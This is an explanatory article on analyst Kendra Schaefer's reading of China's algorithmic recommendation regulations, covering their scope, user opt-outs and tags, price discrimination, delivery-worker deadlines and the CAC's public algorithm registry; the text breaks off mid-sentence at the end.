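# Kendra Schaefer on China's 2021 algorithmic recommendation regulations

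## Kendra Schaefer and the rules she was reading

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions are China's national rules for recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide which videos, goods or search results a person sees and, on delivery and ride-hailing platforms, which job a worker gets next. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, published a draft on 27 August 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, was among the first to explain them in English. She posted a summary on Twitter the day the draft came out, and reporters and podcast hosts repeatedly consulted her about the rules.

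Schaefer worked in web design before she turned to Chinese law. In about spring 2024 she told a Georgetown University podcast that she had gone to China at 19, studied Mandarin in Beijing and written code on the side as foreign companies were arriving. She opened a small web studio. In the mid-2000s China began to tighten the Great Firewall, its system for blocking foreign sites. Her clients wanted to know the rules, so she began reading policy documents with friends who did that for a living. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's speaker biography, *Kendra Schaefer*, she arrived in 2002, worked early on as a "pixel-pusher" and has consulted on more than 150 digital projects.

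Trivium advises companies and investors on Chinese policy. The Next Web's *All Articles By Kendra Schaefer*, an older author page, lists her as Trivium's Creative Tech Director. By August 2021 the press was calling her head of tech policy research, and Trivium co-founder Andrew Polk still introduced her that way on the Trivium China Podcast in mid-2026. The Hinrich Foundation's *Kendra Schaefer* also lists her as a partner in the firm.

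### What a recommendation algorithm does

A recommendation algorithm starts from a log of behaviour. On a short-video app the log holds what each person watched and for how long, which accounts they follow and which links they press. From this the software builds a profile, partly in readable keywords (user tags) and partly in numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. When the person opens the app, the system pulls a manageable set of candidate videos out of the millions on offer and estimates, for each one, how likely this person is to finish it, like it or share it. It then combines the estimates into a score. A common form is a weighted sum:

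score = w₁ × P(finish) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share)

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company chooses. With made-up weights of 1, 2 and 5, a video with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.02 scores 0.9. It ranks below one with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, which scores 1.05, even though the person is more likely to watch the first video to the end. The software sorts by score, shows the top of the list and logs what the person does next, which changes the next list.

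Companies' own descriptions are much vaguer. The BBC's *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government* reported in August 2022 that the shopping site Taobao said its algorithm worked from users' "digital footprint and historical search data". Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, listed clicks, comments, likes and dislikes as inputs.

### The regulator and the timetable

The CAC grew out of the propaganda department. On the Georgetown podcast, Schaefer said it was formed in 2011 and gained official standing in 2014. She said officials at first thought of the internet as a digital newspaper, so they put the people who already censored newspapers in charge of it. The agency later took on data security, a more technical job that she thought it had struggled with. She contrasted the CAC with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which she called a body of engineers.

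The draft came from the CAC alone. *Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2021) put all thirty articles into English the same day for DigiChina, a Stanford University project. The CAC took comments until 26 September. The draft's last article leaves the month and day of entry into force blank but gives the year as 2021, so the agency seems to have hoped to bring the rules into force sooner than it did.

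The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the final text at an office meeting on 16 November 2021. The heads of four agencies signed the order on 31 December, and the CAC posted it on 4 January 2022. Another English translation of its title is *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022). The other signatories were the State Administration for Market Regulation, the Ministry of Public Security, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. No labour ministry signed, which is odd for a text with an article on couriers' pay and rest, though Article 3 leaves room for "other relevant departments". The final version has 35 articles, adds provisions on fake news and the elderly, and raises the fines. The article on workers moved from 17 in the draft to 20 in the final text, so article numbers in commentary from August 2021 may not match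 the law in force.

### Five kinds of algorithm

Article 2 defines the technology by listing five types. The Provisions do not explain the five names, so the glosses here are ordinary-language ones.

- **Generation and synthesis:** software that produces text, images, sound or video.
- **Personalised push:** software that picks items for one person from that person's record. The Diplomat's *Understanding China’s Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) gave the feed on Weibo, a social media platform, as an example.
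- **Ranking and selection:** software that puts items in order or picks out highlights, as in a chart or a list of hot topics.
- **Retrieval and filtering:** software that answers a search or screens items out.
- **Scheduling and decision-making:** software that assigns orders, routes, deadlines or pay.

The list is open-ended, since the Chinese wording ends with the equivalent of "and other such". Only one of the five types is personalised by definition, so a reader who takes "recommendation algorithm" to mean a feed tuned to one person's taste has about a fifth of the scope in mind.

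### Function and product

Schaefer made this breadth her main point on the Sinica podcast in late April 2023. "The function of the algorithm is what got regulated," she told the host, Kaiser Kuo. Most people, she said, hear "recommendation engine" and think of shopping suggestions, or of ads and posts on social media. The Chinese rules also covered the software that sets delivery workers' schedules. The China Project's *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* transcribes the full episode.

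Schaefer defined the regulators' target as any algorithm that takes in constantly updated data from a large group of users, whether shoppers, couriers, ride-hailing drivers or people swiping through Douyin, and turns it into a recommendation. Her example was a courier who runs red lights and makes a delivery in 15 minutes, after which the next courier is expected to match that time. Under her definition, a courier's schedule and a video feed work the same way, by turning past behaviour into an instruction or a suggestion. She warned listeners that "this isn't exactly from the regulation text", and the difference between her definition and Article 2 matters in one of three test cases.

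A video feed such as Douyin's is an easy case, on which Schaefer's definition and the legal one agree. It uses personalised push, ranking and filtering, so it falls under three of the five types.

It takes more argument to show that the rules cover a ride-hailing dispatcher, the program that matches drivers to passengers. It is plainly a scheduling algorithm, but Article 2 also requires the technology to provide something "to users". The draft called this "information content", a phrase that suits an article or a video much better than a pick-up address. The final text says only "information", which removes the objection that a pick-up address isn't content. The CAC may have meant nothing by the edit, since the draft already had an article on work dispatch. Article 20 also deals expressly with work scheduling. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology law at Leiden University, had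 read the draft as covering ride-hailing too. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), he described "Internet information services" as an umbrella term that runs from social media to ride-hailing.

Creemers also pointed out that the rules are not meant for government bodies, a limit that Schaefer's formula leaves out. A city that ran the same dispatch program for its own purposes would not be covered. A factory that uses scheduling software on an internal network probably wouldn't be either, because Article 2 applies only to algorithms used to provide internet information services.

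Schaefer's definition and the legal one differ on whether a static list of bestsellers counts. Suppose a bookshop's app shows every visitor the same hundred titles, which a program sorted once by last year's sales. Her description excludes the list because it takes in no new data and isn't personalized. Article 2 appears to cover it as ranking and selection, since the article sets no condition about updates or the number of users. User numbers appear only in Article 23, as one criterion for grading providers. Article 11 names lists among the places where providers should display material in line with "mainstream" values, and Article 14 forbids using algorithms to manipulate lists. If an employee typed in the hundred titles by hand, Article 2 would not cover the list by itself, because no algorithm would be involved. Article 11 might still apply if the app ran recommendations elsewhere, since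 it deals with the provider's pages as a whole.

So the law is wider than her paraphrase, in a way that supports her argument. Her slogan has a different weakness. A service's function decides whether the Provisions cover it, but many of the duties that follow depend on what the service is for and who uses it. A news service needs a licence under Article 13. Other rules cover price discrimination by sellers, pay and rest on platforms that schedule work, and services for children or old people. Knowing that a company runs a ranking algorithm is therefore not enough to tell which of these rules apply to it.

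Schaefer went further on the podcast and treated regulation by function as a habit of Chinese regulators. Her second example was the set of rules on "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other machine-made media, which took effect in January 2023 and which she said also covered chatbots. The other guest, Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, gave a somewhat different account, in which regulators issued separate rules for livestreaming, comment sections, instant messaging and algorithms as each new technology caused trouble. The timing supports Daum's account, because "generation and synthesis" was already the first type in the Provisions, yet the CAC still wrote the deep synthesis rules and, within months of their taking effect, drafted a third set for generative AI. Both accounts can be right if new products prompt the rules and officials then draft them broadly, by function. Schaefer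 said something close to this about ChatGPT, which she said "clearly" fitted the deep synthesis rules but raised questions about training data that those rules had not addressed.

Other observers describe the same spread in the Provisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarised them as duties on content recommendation, rights for the people who receive it and protection for gig workers under algorithmic scheduling. MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026) reported in May 2026 that one CAC campaign was similarly broad, covering food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce and travel booking. Meituan, the delivery company, responded with 13 measures covering both its recommendation and dispatch systems, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). This is good evidence that officials see a product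 feed and a rider's route as one regulatory problem, but weaker evidence that function is the organising idea, because the companies in the campaign all belong to one sector, which MLex calls lifestyle services.

### What she said, and when

Schaefer never published a long analysis of the Provisions under her own name. Her views appear in short pieces, several of which are reprints of others.

The earliest is Schaefer's Twitter thread of 27 August 2021 about the draft regulations. Jeremy Goldkorn, editor-in-chief of The China Project, quoted it at length that day in his *Editor’s note for Friday, August 27, 2021* (2021). His excerpts cover the keywords that platforms attach to users, the opt-out, minors, drivers' working conditions and price discrimination. They end with her verdict that Chinese technology regulation had now "gone beyond" the EU's data rules. Goldkorn trimmed the thread,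 and the opening words of the item on drivers, in square brackets, are his. A Reuters report, *China swoops on algorithms in latest tech clampdown* (Goh, 2021), included the same verdict in almost the same words.

Schaefer also commented on the final text in January 2022, when she told Sixth Tone, in *China’s New Algorithm Rules Take Aim at Big Tech Companies*, that the rules reflected some of the biggest concerns in Chinese society. China Economic Review's *China increases big tech algorithm control*, a digest of a report by the business outlet Caixin, contains the identical sentence. When the CAC published its first list of registered algorithms in August 2022, she told both the BBC and Fortune (McGregor, 2022, *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*) that she knew of no other country with such a public list.

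Trivium's own notes are unsigned and mostly behind a paywall, so their wording can't safely be attributed to Schaefer. The free opening of Trivium China's *CAC makes history with draft algorithm regulations* (2021), dated the same day as the draft, calls the rules "possibly the world's strictest" of their kind. Trivium sells policy briefings, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. But the note already covers topics from targeted ads to delivery schedules, which shows that the point about scope predates 2023. Trivium China's *Is ByteDance exporting Chinese algorithm governance standards?* (2021), published on 17 December, discusses changes that TikTok had just made to its recommendation settings.

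The podcasts are the fullest source for how Schaefer thinks, but also the most loosely worded. The April 2023 Sinica episode was about the draft rules for generative AI and covered the Provisions only as background. The Georgetown interview was about Chinese internet governance in general. She returned to the Sinica Podcast on 4 June 2025 for *Seeking the Next DeepSeek*, to discuss her paper on the CAC's registry of generative AI tools. By mid-2026 she was talking about whether Beijing would restrict the export of open AI models.

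## What the rules give users, shoppers and delivery workers

Most of what the Provisions offer ordinary people is in four articles. Article 17 covers the opt-out and user tags, Article 16 covers disclosure, Article 21 covers prices, and Article 20 covers couriers and drivers.

### The opt-out

Article 17 first requires the company either to let users choose "to not target their individual characteristics" or to offer them "a convenient option to switch off algorithmic recommendation services" (translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*). When a user switches the service off, the company must stop providing it at once.

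Under the first route, a video app can still rank videos by total views, as long as the ranking doesn't depend on who is watching. The second route, read literally, would also remove search and ranking, because Article 2 counts both as algorithmic recommendation. A shopping app without them would be close to useless, so companies have good reason to take the first route.

China already had versions of the opt-out when Schaefer listed it in her August 2021 thread. Creemers told Schoenmakers (2021), in *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms*, that a 2019 consumer law required an off switch wherever an online service relied on automated decisions. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general privacy law, took effect four months before the Provisions. It also requires companies to let people refuse personalised content and targeted ads (Taipei Times, 2021). The final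 Provisions added a penalty. Under the draft, a company with no opt-out risked only the penalties in other laws, but the final text applies the Provisions' own fines to breaches of any part of Article 17.

On 2 March 2022, a day after the rules took effect, the Chinese news site Guancha published a test by Xiong Jie, an IT professional. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published an English translation, *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong found switches for turning off personalised recommendations on Taobao and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, but in several big apps he had to hunt for them even though he knew what he was looking for. After he turned personalisation off on Zhihu, he counted at most three new items a day in his feed. Old answers kept reappearing, sometimes twice on the same page, while posts from the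 site's own hot list never appeared. He suspected Zhihu of deliberately limiting the feed so that people would leave personalisation on.

Article 17 doesn't bar a company from denying its product to someone who switches the algorithm off, although Creemers had said that companies could not do this. A thin feed also isn't quite a denial of service. Xiong's rough count covers a single app in early 2022, so it can't show how well the switches work now.

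It is even harder to establish how many people turn personalised recommendations off. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, predicted for DigiChina in August 2021 that few Douyin users would, because the recommendations are so much of the app's appeal. When Apple began asking iPhone users about tracking, 84 percent opted out, according to the Taipei Times. That seems to count against Toner's prediction, but Apple put the question on the screen, and people who refused tracking kept much the same app. A Douyin user has to find a setting and then accept a feed that is no longer personalised. Xiong proposed requiring express permission before any personalisation starts, on the model of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

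### Choosing and deleting tags

Schaefer thought the most interesting part of the draft was the control it gave users over their tags. The draft required companies to let people "choose, revise, or delete" the keywords attached to their profiles. Huld (2021), in *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, called this a world first for algorithm regulation. Neither the draft nor the final version mentions a right to see one's tags, but people can't choose among tags that the app hides, so Schaefer's description of the rule as a way to "see and delete" them seems fair.

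The final text no longer includes "revise". Schaefer's explanation was technical: platforms use pre-set tags, which users can choose or delete but can't rewrite. This is conjecture. It fits the two remaining verbs, but companies may equally have complained that free editing would let people enter false information into their ad targeting, and the CAC gave no reasons for the article that would settle the question. The practical loss is small if the list of tags is long, because a user who deletes "new parent" and chooses "cyclist" has effectively revised her profile.

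The final version also dropped a more important provision, the draft's outright ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags." Article 10 now forbids only tags built on unlawful or harmful keywords, so it may well allow tags that mark someone as poor or gullible.

Toner saw a deeper limit to the right to delete tags. She wrote that the readable tags are only a small part of how Douyin picks a video, and that the exact clips a person watches, and for how long, count at least as much. If someone deletes the tag "dogs" after finishing forty dog videos, the log still holds all forty, so the program still predicts that she will finish the next one and keeps showing her dog videos. TikTok already let users download their records, but Toner described the download as a giant spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and watch times. The right to delete tags helps most on a simple system that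 runs on keywords and least on the kind of app that first made people worry about recommendation algorithms.

### Disclosure and explanation

Article 16 requires companies to tell users clearly that a service uses an algorithm and to publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. When the final text came out in January 2022, Schaefer read it as a move from disclosure on request to disclosure by default. She was mistaken about this general description of the algorithm. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) has almost the same duty in Article 14, and it didn't depend on a user's request. If anything, the final version is slightly looser, because companies have to publish only the "main" mechanisms.

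Schaefer was more accurate about explanations for individuals. Under the draft, people who believed that an algorithm had seriously affected their interests could demand an explanation and a remedy. New America's *What We Can Learn From China's Proposed AI Regulations* described this as a right to request them and called its enforcement unclear. The final Article 17 no longer mentions a request, and a company whose algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests must give an explanation and "bear related liability according to the law".

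It is doubtful whether this improved the user's position. A woman who sells clothes through livestreams might lose her audience overnight after a change in the ranking. Under the draft, her belief that the algorithm had hurt her was enough to trigger the duty to explain, and she could also demand that the platform fix the problem. Under the final text, the platform must explain without being asked, but only if the effect was "major", and the platform is the first to judge that. If it decides the effect was not major, she can use the complaints channel that Article 22 requires. Under either version, the explanation may be of little use. Toner pointed out that the technology for explaining such systems was immature, and that Europeans had argued for years, without settling it, over whether the GDPR contains a similar right.

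### Two shoppers, two prices

Schaefer illustrated algorithmic price discrimination with two shoppers who see different prices for the same thing. A made-up example shows why a company would do this. A hotel site knows from past bookings that Ms Li will pay up to 400 yuan for a room, while Mr Wang, a new customer, will pay no more than 300. If the site charges both of them 300 yuan, it takes in 600. If it charges both 400, Mr Wang leaves and it takes in 400. If it charges each of them their limit, it takes in 700, and the 100 yuan it gains over the 300-yuan price comes entirely from Ms Li, its loyal customer.

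In China the practice goes by a phrase that Creemers translated as "using big data to kill the mature", where "the mature" are regular customers. The AI Now Institute described a cartoon in which a man protests to a phone holding a cleaver that he is an old customer, and the phone replies that it knows. The public has been angry about the practice since at least early 2018, according to Competition Policy International's *Algorithmic Price Discrimination on Online Platforms and Antitrust Enforcement*. Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, told DigiChina that platforms also charged more to people with expensive phones or a history of big spending.

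Article 21 forbids companies from using algorithms for "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices and other terms based on consumers' tendencies or trading habits. What the article prohibits depends almost entirely on the word "unreasonably", which the Provisions don't define. For example, the hotel site could list the room at 400 yuan and send Wang a 100-yuan coupon for new customers. Li would still pay what she paid before, but many people would call the coupon ordinary marketing.

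The PIPL had already banned unreasonable price differences in automated decisions, as Creemers and Huld noted. Article 21 has no fine of its own, so officials who want to punish a company have to use the PIPL or another law. The article mainly restated the ban in a text that the market regulator co-signed and that specifically lists shopping habits as a forbidden basis for such price differences.

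Later events suggest that the practice survived both texts. Trivium China's *Ferreting out discrepancies* (2022) reported that the Beijing Consumers' Association released a survey of it on 1 March 2022, the day the Provisions took effect. A CAC campaign then had platforms check their own algorithms by the end of 2024, according to Global Neighbours' *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer*. On 7 January 2026, several agencies announced another set of rules against charging people different prices for the same goods, which Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) described as an answer to a "long-criticized practice". The agencies would have had little reason to write these rules if the first two texts had worked, although regulators sometimes restate a ban just to add detail.

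### Riders and the clock

Under Article 20, a platform that dispatches work must protect workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays. It must also "establish and perfect" the algorithms behind orders, pay, working time, rewards and penalties. The draft had only a general duty to workers, so the mention of pay and rest is an improvement. But the article contains no numbers, such as a maximum shift length or a minimum time per kilometre, and it lets the company decide how to "perfect" its algorithms.

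Schaefer's example of the courier who runs red lights explains what there is to perfect. Imagine a system that sets each deadline at the average of the last five delivery times on a route, where a law-abiding rider needs 20 minutes. One rider jumps the lights and takes 15. The next deadline is

(20 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 15) / 5 = 19 minutes

The second rider can't legally make the trip in 19 minutes, so he runs a red light and arrives on time. The platform logs his 19 minutes but not the red light, and the next deadline drops to 18.8 minutes. If every later rider takes exactly the time allowed, the deadline dips below 18 minutes and then settles at about 18.3. It never returns to 20, even though only one rider ever beat his deadline. Slow, legal rides would raise the average, but riders avoid them because the platform punishes lateness.

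Real dispatch systems are far more complicated, but riders described the same steady tightening of time limits. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. A former station manager for Meituan remembered the limit for a three-kilometre delivery falling from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. A rider in Beijing for Ele.me, the other big delivery platform, had always been given at least 32 minutes for two kilometres until one day in October 2019, when the system gave him 30, and the limit never went back up to 32. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called riders' speeding and wrong-way riding an "inverse algorithm", their only way of responding to the algorithm that set their times. According to police figures, roughly one rider was killed or hurt every two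 days in Shanghai in the first half of 2017.

The article drew more than three million views on Weibo alone. Within a day, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway, and Ele.me gave customers a button to offer to wait five minutes longer. Many people thought the button passed the problem to the customer. The changes were small, as the title of Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) suggests. That November, the CAC urged tech companies not to make consumers "prisoners to algorithms". In January 2021, an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over 5,000 yuan in withheld wages.

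Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, trace the article on workers to this outcry. They argue that the state tolerated journalists and academics who criticised the big platforms because it was already turning against those companies. It did not tolerate riders who organised, and police detained those who tried to call strikes. This may help explain why Article 20 puts duties on companies but gives workers no say in how the algorithm runs.

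A month before the draft Provisions, seven government bodies, including the CAC, had issued much more specific guidance. It told platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate" algorithm instead of the "strictest algorithm". In the toy example, that could mean basing the deadline on lawful riding times and excluding the 15-minute run.

The platforms say they have done something similar. In its filing with the CAC, Meituan stated that it calculates four estimates of the delivery time and shows the longest on the order page. Ele.me stated that it does not use the minimum time and that riders can ask for more in difficult conditions. These are the companies' own descriptions, though an employee at one of them confirmed to Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top engineering priority. Article 20 was not the only cause of the changes, since the first concessions came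 in 2020 and the guidance came before the draft. In May 2026, more than four years after the article took effect, dispatch was again among the systems that Meituan promised to fix.

### Had China gone beyond Europe?

On the day the draft came out, Schaefer's claim that China had gone beyond the EU's data rules was easy to defend. The GDPR, in force since 2018, lets people object to profiling for direct marketing and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. It has no article on video feeds, user tags or delivery deadlines. Kyle Freeman, a lawyer at Dezan Shira & Associates, likewise told Barrett that the draft went far beyond the GDPR's scope (*Beijing's new algorithm laws are a global first*, 2021). Techdirt's *China's New Internet Regulations, Building On Western Internet Regulations* repeated Schaefer's point but presented it as a warning to Western lawmakers.

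A wider scope does not necessarily mean stronger protection, however. In many cases, Europe's consent rules require companies to ask first, while China's opt-out leaves users to find a switch. The GDPR also binds public authorities. Creemers said that Europeans have a right to privacy against everyone as a matter of principle, while Chinese rules are meant to solve particular problems. Schaefer made a similar contrast on the Sinica podcast in 2023, when she said that in Europe the law protects people's data from both government and companies, whereas in China "the government and I" protect the data from companies and hackers. She called this "a wild oversimplification", but it points to a large area, protecting data from the government, where China had not caught up with the EU at all.

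According to Panoptykon's *Fixing Recommender Systems*, the first duties under the EU's Digital Services Act took effect on 25 August 2023 for nineteen very large platforms and search engines. These services must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. They must also submit to independent audits, which the Provisions do not require. China's opt-out came about eighteen months earlier and covers services of any size. The EU act has no equivalent of China's right to delete tags.

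Since 2022, EU consumer law has required sellers to tell buyers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but unlike China's Article 21, it doesn't ban the practice in "unreasonable" cases. The EU was slowest to act on workers, adopting a directive on platform work only in 2024 and giving member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive is much more detailed than Article 20, and gives workers rights to an explanation and to human review of decisions such as suspending their accounts.

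Schaefer was right about recommendation algorithms in August 2021, but she referred to "data regulations" as a whole, which was too broad even then. In April 2023 she still held that Chinese consumer protections often went further than those of Western democracies, but she spelled out the comparison only for the United States, where she said users had far less privacy protection "on paper".

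## The public registry of algorithms

Besides informing their users, many companies must file details of their algorithms with the CAC, which publishes part of each filing. The filing system opened on 1 March 2022, when the Provisions took effect, and China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) noted that the public could look up filings there. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, recalled that the duty to file had drawn little comment at first. Trivium was an exception, publishing an unsigned note, *CAC launches algorithm registration system* (2022), on the day the system opened.

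### Who has to file

Article 24 covers recommendation services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", in the translation by Toner and colleagues. Roughly, these are services that can sway opinion or move people to act, but the Provisions define neither phrase. A company must file within ten working days of launching such a service, report any later change within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty if it closes the service. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number, which the company must display on its app or website with a link to the public entry. A company that doesn't file risks a warning and, if it refuses to comply or the case is serious, a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

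Read literally, the test in Article 24 should cover little beyond news and social media. The law firm Linklaters expected this, but the first published batch also included software that recommends jobs and consumer goods, arranges food delivery and turns speech into text. The speech-to-text function in DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, has no obvious ability to mobilise society. The wording of Article 24 was therefore a poor guide to who filed. Linklaters suggested that companies might have been eager to look obedient, or that provincial officials might have been telling them to file in doubtful cases.

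### What goes into the form

The CAC published a user manual for the system in February 2022. The newsletter Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* went through it field by field. The form asks about three things:

- **The company:** its name, registration number, address, business licence and number of monthly active users.
- **The product:** what it does, who uses it and how they reach it, whether they must register under their real names, and whether the product had prior government approval.
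- **The algorithm:** its name, type, version, launch date and field of use, a description of up to 200 characters, and yes-or-no answers on whether the inputs include biometric data or identity information.

The company also uploads two files of up to 20 megabytes each. One is the company's own assessment of the algorithm's security, which the public never sees. The other is the description that the company proposes to publish.

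Another part of the form has spaces for the name and a short description of each open-source or in-house training data set. Sheehan and Du treated this part as required, but Pekingnology read the same manual and concluded that all of it was optional. The difference matters because an expert could learn more about how an algorithm behaves from the data sets than from anything else on the form. The manual shows only the headings of two more pages, one on the algorithm's "strategy" and one on its risks and how the company prevents them.

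Sheehan and Du compared the filings to model cards, the short fact sheets that some AI developers publish about their models. Model cards focus on performance, often including how well a model works for different groups of people, while the Chinese form focuses on security risks as the government defines them. Sheehan and Du also noted that the government and the public get different versions of a filing, so citizens have little chance to look for bias themselves.

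### The first list

On 12 August 2022 the CAC published its first list, with 30 algorithms from 24 companies. The list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), gives each algorithm's name, type, owner, product and filing number, plus a sentence or so on its purpose. All five legal types appear, but 17 of the 30 entries are personalised push. The more revealing entries include one from the search company Baidu for a program that finds and deals with illegal posts, and one in which Tencent says its news app ranks top stories using "intervention strategies".

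Schaefer told McGregor that she knew of no equivalent abroad to "a public facing list of every piece of code" that manages people's online decisions. Taken literally, that description is wrong, because the list contained no code, as McGregor pointed out in the same article, and was far from complete. The technology blog Interconnected noticed that the ride-hailing company Didi, the shopping sites JD and Pinduoduo, and the video site Bilibili were missing, although close competitors or similar services were on the list. Kuaishou, a short-video app, had registered the software behind its visual effects, while Douyin, which offers the same kind of effects, had registered only its feed.

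Some of these gaps may just reflect timing, since the CAC said it would keep adding to the list. Schaefer clearly didn't believe that the code was public, because she told McGregor that the CAC's own access to it was "a big question mark". Her remark about the registry is more accurate if it describes a catalogue in which a national regulator named individual commercial algorithms and briefly told the public what each was for.

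### Weibo's hot search list

Weibo's "hot search" list shows how little an entry may explain. The list ranks the topics that people on the platform are talking about. The August table says only that the algorithm sorts topics by data on searches, discussion and sharing. Weibo's fuller public filing, which Sheehan and Du quote, amounts to a formula:

heat = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

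Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a film star's divorce scores 50 for searches, 30 for discussion and 20 for sharing, with a coefficient of 0.8. Its heat is (50 + 30 + 20) × 0.8 = 80. A flood scores 30, 20 and 10, with a coefficient of 1.5, so its heat is 60 × 1.5 = 90. The flood ranks first, although the divorce scores higher on all three counts. If the divorce had a coefficient of 1.0, its heat would be 100 and it would rank first.

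So the order can depend on the coefficient, and the formula doesn't show how Weibo calculates it. The formula also omits the period over which Weibo counts searches, and a list for the past ten minutes would look very different from one for the past day. A reader can't tell whether a celebrity's repost counts for more than an ordinary user's, or how Weibo discounts fake accounts.

The formula has no term for human editors either. But Article 11, which calls for "mainstream" material, also covers hot search terms and requires "mechanisms for manual intervention". If Weibo complies, its published formula can't fully explain its hot search list.

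Sheehan and Du thought an outsider could more or less have guessed the formula, since much of it was already public. In August 2021, when users suspected its top 50 list was commercially manipulated, Weibo said an algorithm calculated each topic's popularity from factors including the volume of searches, posts and interactions (Zhang 2021, *Weibo Denies Top 50 List Is Commercially Manipulated*).

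### Whether the state obtained the code

When the list came out, some observers thought the CAC had obtained the algorithms themselves. Interconnected said its author knew of no earlier case of a major regulator gaining such access. It added that the CAC effectively had TikTok's algorithm too, because TikTok and Douyin share technology.

The manual gives little support to the claim that companies must submit source code. None of the pages it shows includes a request for code, and a 200-character description is too short to contain any. Sheehan and Du concluded in December 2022 that the government did not appear to have gained direct access to the algorithms or code, and said that other reporting supported them. Pekingnology had warned readers in August that the details were "not as sexy as the headlines sound", and had reached much the same view about access.

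Douyin's public entry, one of the longer ones, mostly describes the usual method of scoring videos by how likely a user is to interact with them. To keep people from seeing only what they already like, the system also mixes in categories they seldom watch and one random item. A competent programmer could build a video feed from this description but couldn't copy Douyin or TikTok, because the entry leaves out the trained model, the weights and the data.

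The evidence that companies did not hand over code is strong for the public entries and weaker for what they submit in private. The self-assessment could contain almost anything, and the manual leaves two pages of the form blank. Article 28 also requires companies to give officials "technical, data, etc., support" during inspections, so an official who wanted to see code would not need the registry. It was therefore fair for Schaefer to answer with a question mark in August 2022, and the manual has since resolved only part of the uncertainty.

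### Filing and licensing

Under the Provisions, a company can launch an algorithm first and file afterwards. Article 25 lets the CAC reject a filing only if the papers are incomplete, although officials can order changes after a separate security assessment. A licence, by contrast, requires the company to wait for permission before it launches. A news app needs both a filing and a news licence.

The distinction became harder to draw when the CAC extended the system to generative AI. The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 repeated the filing requirement, and the generative AI rules of July 2023 referred to the 2022 Provisions for the procedure, so on paper a chatbot and a video feed go through the same filing procedure. The Carnegie Endowment describes the registry as a tool that later became a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance.

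In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process described two parallel systems. The original algorithm filing was fairly easy. Products that offered generative AI to the public then needed a second registration. The company had to submit its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, among other documents, and create test accounts so that officials could try the model before launch. If the officials disliked the answers, the company adjusted the model and tried again, sometimes for several rounds.

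Scholars disagreed about whether this was registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many AI firms merely had to register with local offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like a licence, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, though the lawyers interviewed sometimes contradicted one another and said the procedure kept changing. The 2022 filing requirement for recommendation algorithms remains in force alongside the newer system. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's guide to Chinese AI rules, still listed the requirement among companies' duties in April 2026.

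### Schaefer's count of generative AI tools

In 2025 Trivium published Schaefer's study of the registry, *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had surprised foreign observers early that year with a language model that rivalled the best Western ones, and Schaefer wanted to know how many similar companies they might be overlooking. She collected the CAC's records of generative AI up to April 2025 in a spreadsheet, which she made available to other researchers. It contains 3,234 deep synthesis algorithms from the older system and 505 entries from the newer one. It leaves out ordinary recommendation algorithms, so it doesn't show how many feeds or dispatch systems companies had filed by then.

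Schaefer called the resulting 3,739 entries "generative algorithmic tools". They range from DeepSeek's models to a program that makes product photos for online shops. She estimated that about 2,000 companies were responsible for them, after allowing for subsidiaries. To find the more serious developers, she separated out the 1,104 tools that companies offered to other businesses to build into their own software. These came from about 650 companies. The filter is sensible but rough, because a company can sell a simple tool to other businesses as easily as an advanced one.

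She also found that:

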